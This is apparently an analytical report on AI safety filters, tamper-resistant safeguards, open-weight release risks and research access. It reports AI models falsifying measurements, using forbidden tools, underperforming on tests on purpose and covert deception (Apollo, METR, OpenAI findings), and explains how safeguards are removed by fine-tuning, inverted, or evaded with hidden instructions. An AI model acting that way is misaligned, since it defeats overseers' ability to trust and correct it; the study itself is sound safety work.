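Vanderelst and Winfield built a small version of such a filter for a humanoid robot, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the rules and a second robot in place of a person. In four experiments, the filter enabled the robot to keep the "person" from harm. The task was simple enough for a simulator that only projected each robot's motion forward. Predicting the effects of a business plan or software is far harder.

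They accept that designers could spread ethical judgement throughout a robot's controller, as it probably is in animals. They prefer a separate layer because engineers can use the same one on many robots, test it independently and swap in different rules for different jobs. For the same reasons, a filter could be useful to people who did not build it.

A modern version would replace the simulator with an AI model. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a system that would pursue no goals of its own and would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm.

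#### Classifying outputs

An output filter checks what the problem-solver has produced. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) explains that checking the request isn't enough, because an ordinary question about a pesticide's toxicity can lead to an answer that, after several paragraphs, becomes instructions for making the pesticide.

The filter checks an answer while another model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The system stops the answer if one estimate reaches 97.5%, which catches short harmful answers, or if two in a row reach 70%, which catches answers that gradually become harmful.

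The first version mostly ignored the answers. Nearly all the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could do well by judging the question alone. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They improved it with more such pairs, including many answers that began safely and became harmful later.

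Output filters work best when the harm is visible in the text. If the farm planner's whole output is "take the second action", the text contains nothing for a filter to flag.

### Filters that developers have released

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was an early filter that anyone could download. It is a language model that compares requests or answers with a list of risk categories and labels them safe or unsafe. Meta also released the weights of its general models, so it did not release only the filter.

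OpenAI came closer to the filter-only proposal in October 2025. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight filters, with 20 and 120 billion weights, while the company kept its most capable models private. A developer gives the filter a written policy and some content, and the filter reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating. A company can change its rules by editing the policy, whereas changing the rules of an older filter meant collecting new examples and retraining it, as Fortune (2025) explains.

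The filters are an open version of a tool that OpenAI uses itself. For sensitive subjects such as biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast filters over everything, then uses the reasoning filter to examine what they flag. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

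Other releases are narrower. Mila (2026), an AI research institute in Montreal, announced an early version of an open-source filter to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves. OpenAI has published policies on teenagers' safety for use with its filter, which developers can adopt instead of writing their own. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic keeps its Claude models private but planned to share the approach through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

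#### How well they score

Researchers usually test filters on requests and answers that people have already labelled safe or unsafe. Two numbers matter. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

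A filter with 80% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of about 85%. Lenin and colleagues collected average F1 scores in English from several reports.

| Filter | Weights (billions) | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 79.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 88.9 | 82.5 |
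| HaloGuard (1.0 for requests, 2.0 for answers) | 0.8 | 90.9 | 83.6 |

HaloGuard's top ranking deserves some caution. Its makers compiled the comparison and chose HaloGuard 2.0's thresholds on the same tests. They also designed its extra training around its mistakes on those tests, although they kept the test items out of the training data. Still, the scores show that newer filters, some of them much smaller, clearly beat Llama Guard.

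Performance also varies widely around the average. In *RealGuard* (2026), the F1 score of Llama Guard 3 ranges from 54 to 99.5 depending on the set of requests. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of attacks on AI agents, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Its makers had trained it to recognise harmful content, and this skill carried over only partly to these attacks.

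Filters that read a written policy should adapt better to new rules. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 score of 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard on a test of adaptability, and 91.3% for Shieldstral itself. OpenAI's own test was stricter in one respect, because it gave the filter several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did better on it than GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model rather than a filter.

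### What the error rates mean in use

A filter that looks accurate in tests can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The filter stops 950 of the harmful requests and lets 50 through, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones. If $q$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

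$$\frac{qc}{qc + (1-q)f} = \frac{0.00095}{0.00095 + 0.00999} \approx 8.7\%$$

Real filters have had higher error rates than this on some tests. The smaller version of the filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The table applies such rates to the same million requests.

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
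|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 905 | 42,957 | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (85% caught, 9% wrongly blocked) | 850 | 89,910 | 0.9% |

These figures probably overstate the number of false alarms in ordinary use, since tests often include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some test labels are also wrong. HaloGuard 1.0 reports that correcting for these errors lowered its filter's miss rate to 3.1%, but the filter still flagged 3.2% of harmless requests.

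The F1 score is a poor guide to how often a filter flags harmless requests. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that its own filter scores within one F1 point of the strongest open one while flagging fewer than half as many harmless requests. A developer comparing F1 scores would hardly notice this difference, but users would notice it every day. The users most affected by false alarms are often those with good reasons to ask about dangerous things, such as a nurse who needs to know a drug's fatal dose.

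Suppose a second filter with the same error rates re-examines everything the first one flags, and the two make their mistakes independently. The number of harmless requests blocked then falls from 9,990 to about 100, while the number of harmful requests stopped falls only from 950 to about 903. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

For rarer harms, even a tiny error rate matters. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of harmful queries in tests and raised no false alarms. That is an excellent result, but a test can't prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 300 of them. If only one conversation in a million is dangerous, a false-alarm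 rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous conversation.

A company with trained staff can handle this by having them review what the filter flags. A small developer that downloads the filter may have nobody to do that, and must either block everything it flags or ignore some of it. So the filter may protect people less well once published than it does inside the company that built it.

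### Would the right developers use it?

A filter works only if the person running the problem-solver installs it. The proposal therefore mainly helps developers who would like a filter but lack the money or expertise to build a good one, since other careful developers probably have filters already and hostile ones won't want any. OpenAI lets developers decide "how, if at all" to use the filter's conclusions.

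That middle group probably includes many developers. ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, argues that closed systems concentrate risk and that open tools let everyone from researchers to developers improve online safety. Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle. One specialised processor can run HaloGuard 2.0 on 64 conversations at once and check about 2,700 tokens a second.

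How much partial adoption helps depends on whether users who get a refusal try another service. Suppose 100 services offer equally capable AI, and 90 of them install a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests. If 1,000 people each make one harmful request, spread evenly across the services, the filters stop 855 of them. But if everyone who gets a refusal moves to one of the ten unfiltered services, all 1,000 succeed. A teenager in distress is unlikely to search for a chatbot that encourages suicide, so each service that installs Mila's filter makes some of its users safer. Criminals, however, have every reason to look for an unfiltered service, and even one gives them a way around the filter.

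Laws could raise adoption by requiring filters on public services, but they would do little about people who run a capable model on their own hardware. The argument against publishing general methods is mostly about these people. A free filter is still useful, but it does not make up for publishing the problem-solver as well, because most of the proposal's protection against hostile users comes from keeping the problem-solver private.

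### Whose ethics?

Somebody has to decide what the filter blocks. Vanderelst and Winfield leave that to others, since their subject is how to enforce rules already chosen. They suggest that choosing the rules is manageable for machines with a narrow job, because it is easier to say what makes a good driver than what makes a good person. A filter for a general problem-solver lacks this advantage, since people may ask the solver for almost anything.

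Even specialists disagree about individual cases. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent mistakes by an earlier version of their filter. They attributed 18.1% at least partly to disagreements between their policies and those used in the tests, and 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests. They may have been generous because they were judging their own filter, but disagreement on this scale isn't surprising when their rules contain 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. Reasonable people will differ over some of these, and the differences will be larger between countries with different laws on drugs, assisted dying or political speech.

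If one filter became the standard, the people who built it would settle such questions for millions of others who had no say in them. OpenAI avoids this by letting each developer write the policy. But the filter then enforces whatever rules it is given, which may be lax or even harmful, so it no longer guarantees anything about ethics.

Narrow filters solve part of the problem. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help people build nuclear weapons or encourage children to kill themselves, so filters that block these uses impose little on anyone. But they do not block most harmful uses of a general problem-solver. A filter for dangerous knowledge can also contain some of that knowledge. The NNSA developed a list of signs of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and a weapons builder might learn from the full list which details matter. The US government classified the sequences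 in its germ sensors for a similar reason. Sharing such a filter with selected companies is safer than publishing it.

### Harm that no single request reveals

A request or output filter works well when somebody asks for something plainly harmful in a single request. But a patient person can divide a harmful project into questions that a student might ask. The filter in the example above would have a 95% chance of flagging the whole request, but only about a 1% chance of flagging each harmless-looking question. If the person asks ten such questions, there is only about a 10% chance that the filter flags any of them.

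A filter can work better with more context. OpenAI's filter can judge full conversations as well as single messages, and a service can compare a user's requests over several weeks. But a published filter can only judge what its operator gives it, so it can't connect questions that one person has put to three different companies.

A filter may miss harm even when it can read the whole output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. Each step might look like ordinary management. To recognise the harm, the filter has to work out what would happen if the company followed the plan, much as a filter for the farm planner needs the pollution column.

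### Can a strong filter give little away?

Checking outcomes requires good predictions, which are also a large part of what makes a problem-solver powerful. Anyone with an accurate predictor can build a simple planner by adding a loop that runs many possible actions through the predictor and picks the one with the best predicted result. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offers guarantees that a certain kind of predictor will not develop goals of its own, but acknowledges that these guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in a system that pursues goals. Publishing such a predictor could fail Bostrom's condition, since it would reveal a great deal besides a safety technique.

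A weaker filter would reveal less, but it might not be able to judge what a stronger system does. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says a guardrail should be at least as smart as the AI it monitors.

Ball and colleagues prove a version of this claim using time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A user can put a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle so that the request looks innocent. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the request from an innocent one. The proof assumes that secure puzzles of this kind exist, as many cryptographers believe. They also prove that harmful outputs can sometimes be indistinguishable from safe ones, even for a filter with more computing time than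 the model. They conclude that filters without access to a model's inner workings cannot guarantee safety. This matters for the filter-only proposal because a published filter has to work with models its developers have never seen.

These results show only that some models would defeat such filters, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. In practice, filters that need little computing power catch a great deal of misuse. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a filter can detect a request for a weapon design without being able to produce one. The theory is a reason not to rely on filters for guarantees, especially with very capable systems, but it's a weak argument against publishing filters that stop common kinds of misuse.

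OpenAI could release gpt-oss-safeguard without giving outsiders much new ability because it had built the filter from general models that were already public. A developer whose filter depended on its private problem-solver would have to choose between publishing a weaker filter that misses subtle harms and a strong one that gives outsiders much of the ability it wanted to withhold.

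## Whether a filter can be removed or turned to harm

People can defeat an ethical filter by running the problem-solver without it, retraining a model until its built-in safeguard stops working, or inverting the filter so that it selects what its makers wanted to block. Each method applies to a different kind of release.

| Objection | What someone needs | Releases it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Users can leave out a separable filter | Control of the software that runs the model | Weights or code published with a filter alongside |
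| Users can train away a built-in safeguard | The weights, or a service that offers fine-tuning | Open-weight models and some closed ones |
| Users can invert a filter | The filter itself | Any published filter, including one released alone |

Only inversion is an objection to publishing a filter by itself. If a developer keeps its problem-solver private, outsiders can't run it without the filter or retrain it. Omission and retraining are objections to also releasing the problem-solver and relying on a safeguard to keep it harmless.

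### Running a model without its filter

Anyone who has a model can leave out a separable filter with almost no skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both call filters outside the model "trivial" to disable. Casper and his colleagues still think releasing such filters alongside a model can be very useful, but they leave the filters off their list of safeguards suited to open-weight models.

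Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 privately, for instance, avoids the filter that provided most of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. A better filter would make DeepSeek's own service safer but would not affect private copies.

### The ethical robot experiment

Vanderelst and Winfield, who designed the Ethical Layer for robots, gave the best-known demonstration of inversion in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). They imagine a robot assistant that helps its owner in a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of two cups. The assistant can see the ball and points out the right cup.

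For the laboratory version, they used two Nao robots, which are humanoids 60 cm tall, and marked two "buttons" on the floor. One robot played the human and walked towards a button. The experimenters indicated the correct button only to the other robot, which played the assistant. About once a second, the assistant's program evaluated five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.

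The program predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It worked out the "human's" goal from the direction of movement, and it assumed that the human would follow any advice the assistant gave by pointing. It then gave each robot $j$ a desirability score

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d_j - 0.25)}}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance in metres between that robot's final position and the wrong button. A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The program combined these scores into a total $Q$ and chose the action with the highest total, provided that the choice made enough difference.

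Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculates $Q$. Here $q_h$ is the human's score and $q_e$ is the assistant's.

| Version | $Q$ | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | The assistant does nothing, and the human wins | The assistant points to the correct button, and the human switches and wins |
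| Competitive | $q_e$ | The assistant takes the correct button and blocks the human | The assistant takes the correct button, and the human loses |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | The assistant points to the wrong button, and the human switches and loses | The assistant does nothing, and the human loses |

The scores explain the last row. When the human is walking towards the wrong button, doing nothing leaves the human with a score of 0.08, and pointing to the correct button raises it to nearly 1, so the ethical version points. The aggressive version puts a minus sign in front of these scores, so doing nothing scores −0.08 and pointing scores nearly −1. It therefore stands still and lets the human lose.

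The paper shows three runs of each situation, in a two-button game with a "human" programmed to obey every gesture. More runs would add little, because adding a minus sign reverses any ranking. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone require the same abilities. The experiment can't show how easily a stranger could invert a complicated filter, because the researchers were editing their own short program and knew which line to change.

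Besides the filter, the assistant had software that proposed actions and predicted their results. The changed line only ranked them, so someone who obtained that line alone would still need the rest of the software.

#### Winfield's change of mind

The experiment gradually changed Vanderelst and Winfield's view of ethical robots. In a 2016 preprint, also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they still advocated building them and concluded that laws would have to prevent their misuse. In the 2018 version, they express "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other robots whose failure could kill people. Winfield writes in a 2018 post on the robotics site Robohub, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, that he is now "not so sure" the benefits outweigh the risks, as they had seemed to two years earlier.

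The post describes three risks. A manufacturer might secretly build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. An owner or engineer might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons. Encrypting the rules and making each robot check them with a secure server would help, but Winfield expects determined hackers to steal the keys.

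Winfield also argues that explicit ethics make a robot uniquely vulnerable, because they concentrate its behaviour in a few rules that an attacker can find and change. This is plausible for the laboratory robots but less convincing for cars. Any driverless car must predict where pedestrians will go so that it can avoid them, so leaving out the explicit ethics would not remove the predictions that an attacker could abuse.

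### What a filter knows about harm

A system that judges harm well must contain knowledge of what causes harm, as the farm planner does in its pollution column. In 2022, drug-discovery researchers reported that software built to design safe molecules proposed toxic ones when they reversed its penalty for toxicity.

How much an inverted filter helps someone cause harm depends on what it predicts. If it predicts real effects, such as where a person will walk or what a chemical will do to the body, it can guide a search for harmful options. Most published filters recognise forbidden kinds of text, which is easier. A filter that flags weapon instructions may flag nonsensical instructions as readily as working ones, so inverting it yields text that looks dangerous but may not be.

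Somebody could use the filter from the earlier example, which catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, to collect harmful answers instead of blocking them. Keeping only what it flags would raise the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 8.7%, which would save a lot of reading. But the person would already need a model willing to write harmful answers, and enough expertise to tell which of them would work.

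A filter that applies a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can be turned to harm without changing its code. A government could write a policy that describes criticism of its leaders and use the filter to search for it in citizens' messages. The policy is in effect an objective supplied by the user, so the filter is a small general-purpose method. OpenAI's release probably added little to this danger, because general models that were already public could do the same job, though less conveniently.

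So inversion is a weak objection to publishing an ordinary text filter but a serious one to publishing an accurate predictor of consequences. Unfortunately, catching the subtlest harms requires such a predictor.

### Retraining a model to remove its safeguards

A developer that releases weights has to rely on safeguards inside the model. Ordinary safeguards have very little tamper resistance, meaning that they take little effort to undo. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for safeguards, cites findings that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and that fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken them too. Closed models are also exposed if the provider lets customers fine-tune them. A developer that tests only the original model may therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work.

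#### TAR and its re-tests

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made an early attempt to do better with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, TAR simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and adjusts the model so that they fail. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for weights that minimise

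$$\lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

The first term is large when attacks succeed on average, and the second is large when the model loses ordinary abilities. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

The researchers applied TAR to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, then tested it against as many as 26 attacks, most lasting 500 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives a score of 25%. Its questions cover expert topics that are related to weapons but not hazardous in themselves.

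| Subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The best of the older methods in the comparison let the biosecurity score climb back to 61.3%. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it held up poorly against some kinds of fine-tuning that the training had not simulated. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals instead of hiding knowledge, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time after attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

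The biosecurity result did not hold up when retested. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code and varying only the random choices in the retraining. The best run of every attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's level.

An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so an average success rate per attempt can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

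The dangerous knowledge also seems to have stayed in the model. An early version of the TAR model scored above 45% without any retraining when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Fine-tuning a later version on material that didn't contain the dangerous knowledge brought much of it back. The later version was also overcautious about harmless biology. Qi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in another safeguard, RepNoise.

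They suggest that developers should make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also accept that safeguards like TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, even though a determined attacker will get through.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model tends to keep what it has learned, a developer could try to prevent it from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats.

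Their filter worked in two stages. A list of keywords cleared more than 90% of documents, and a small language model examined the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total.

The filtered models did poorly on the biosecurity questions, about as badly as guessing in one format, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The best safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material.

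The protection has important gaps:

- **Information from outside.** A filtered model can still use dangerous facts that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. Circuit Breaking helped here, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining together with outside information. Still, a person who can find the facts by searching gains less from the model.
- **Habits.** Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, but it does not reliably stop toxic language or make a model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model doesn't need rare facts to be rude or compliant.
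- **Shared knowledge.** Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely bound up with useful ones. Attacking and defending computers, for instance, require much the same skills.

Retraining for 10,000 steps is also not very expensive. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would cost roughly $70 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for R1. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think collecting good training material is harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might take even more expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

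### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a general model with about 120 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

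Retraining cut the model's refusal rate to almost zero without reducing its general abilities, so the built-in refusals offered no lasting protection. OpenAI justified the release by pointing to the model's limited abilities. Even after retraining, it did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach the level in either field.

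gpt-oss seemed to add a small amount of biological risk beyond that of other open models. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so their comparison probably understates what those models could do and exaggerates the risk gpt-oss added.

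OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several sets of biology-related data. The halving had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much more thorough filter, which tried to remove every document on the subject, so the two results need not conflict. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely disclose enough of them for a precise comparison.

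This kind of test is more useful than counting refusals, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers should be required to test retrained versions before they release weights. But a reassuring result covers only the retraining methods available at the time, and people keep inventing better ones while the weights remain public. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a test may miss dangerous abilities.

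The reassurance also came from the model's weakness, and GLM-5.3's cyberattacks show that later open models may not share it.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

The newest work tries to strengthen data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents a method that removes individual words or fragments instead of whole documents, which loses less of the useful text. The paper describes filtering as hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but safer than relying on safeguards added later.

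In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also trained the model against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents.

Tamper resistance was measured by counting how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

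| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering with DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The increase with size is encouraging, and general ability fell only slightly, though performance in biology, the closest subject to medicine, fell more. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. They also used a somewhat different setting for the largest size, so four points may not be enough to establish a trend.

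The protection is weak in absolute terms. About 2 million tokens is the length of 15 to 20 ordinary books, or 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi report that the tested attacks eventually undid every method, including their own.

The two experiments measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though they look far worse. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. A model probably picks up the vocabulary and style of such text long before it understands the subject. Both teams used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so it is unknown how well either safeguard would hold up against a real attacker.

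### Why a published method escapes these safeguards

TAR, data filtering and DETER all protect a particular set of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what the original training cost, because the attacker could then train a new model "without safeguards". Wallace and colleagues make a similar assumption about gpt-oss. These assumptions leave out anyone who has a published training method, the necessary data and enough computing power.

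A developer can't solve this by writing a safeguard into the method. A paper might include steps that filter the data and reward refusals, but a reader can skip them and follow the rest. DeepSeek used safety rewards only in the last stage of training R1, and anyone who uses the published formula can leave them out.

Data filtering offers some indirect protection when a method needs an existing model to start from. Applying DeepSeek's GRPO to a model trained without data on dangerous biology might improve the model's reasoning, but it would not supply the missing facts, which the user would have to find elsewhere. This protection depends on whoever filtered the starting model, though, and it works only if every good starting model has been filtered the same way. Capable models without such filtering are already public, and nobody can recall them.

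Nearly all individuals still can't afford to train a large model, so tamper resistance can be useful against them, but it does nothing against a government or a large company.

### The value of imperfect safeguards

A safeguard that experts can remove may still prevent a lot of harm. Qi and colleagues distinguish between protecting average users from accidents and stopping every deliberate attacker, and they consider progress on the first, easier problem worthwhile. Most people use a model as they find it. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse, or a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service, does not want to remove its safeguards, and durable safeguards would protect both.

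Casual misuse is harder to stop once somebody shares an altered copy, because only one person needs the skill to alter the model and everyone else can download the result. If retraining costs $50,000 and 1,000 people use the altered copy, that is $50 per user. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

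The value of a safeguard also depends on which people it stops. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for the same serious crime. Ten are skilled and each have a 5% chance of succeeding, while the other 90 each have a 0.5% chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. A safeguard that stops all 90 unskilled people and none of the skilled ones reduces the chance to about 40%. That reduction is well worth having, but it is only about a third, even though the safeguard stops 90% of the attackers.

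A safeguard also can't raise the cost of misuse above the price of the nearest substitute. If a filtered model costs $50,000 to retrain, but an equally capable model without a filter is free to download, an attacker will download the second model.

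## Whether safety research needs open access

A company that keeps a model private keeps it from criminals, but also from researchers who would look for its faults. The objection to secrecy is that a developer's own staff will miss some faults, which may then do more harm than open access would have done. The strength of this objection depends on what access outside researchers need. They can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice by asking it questions, but they usually need the model's weights to find out why it does.

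### What each kind of research needs

| Research | Least access that allows it | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model behaves | Queries | The model's full reasoning, and a copy that stays the same between tests |
| Studying a model's internals | Weights | Training data, and copies saved during training |
| Retraining a model to see what changes | Weights, or a developer willing to run the training | The original training code |
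| Repeating someone else's experiment | The same model and test materials | Code and data, if the claim is about training |
| Studying how a training method causes faults | The algorithm, a base model and computing power | Copies saved during training |
| Checking a company's monitoring or risk reports | Internal systems and records | Interviews with staff |

Researchers can do a lot of useful safety work just by querying a model. The safety organisation Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid losing abilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and OpenAI published its findings.

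Testers learn more if they can read a model's full reasoning, which ordinary users of OpenAI's models don't see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions from METR, which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

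Some questions about a model can't be answered without its training data. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) cites other researchers' finding that the open model GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in its training text, so part of its apparent skill at arithmetic may have been memory. Black and colleagues expected the same of OpenAI's GPT-3 but couldn't check because OpenAI had not released the data. This matters for safety too, because a test of a dangerous ability is misleading if the model has already seen the answers.

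Researchers need a model's weights or its developer's help to run retraining experiments. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research trained versions of two closed models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Apollo could not have run this experiment on its own if it could only query the models.

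Only one kind of research in the table needs the algorithm itself. For example, OpenAI reports that by the end of a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve ability, its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what a test was meant to check that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Outsiders can look for similar effects with a published method such as DeepSeek's GRPO. They need a company's secret method only if the fault is unique to that method. The objection that safety research needs open access is therefore much stronger for models than for methods.

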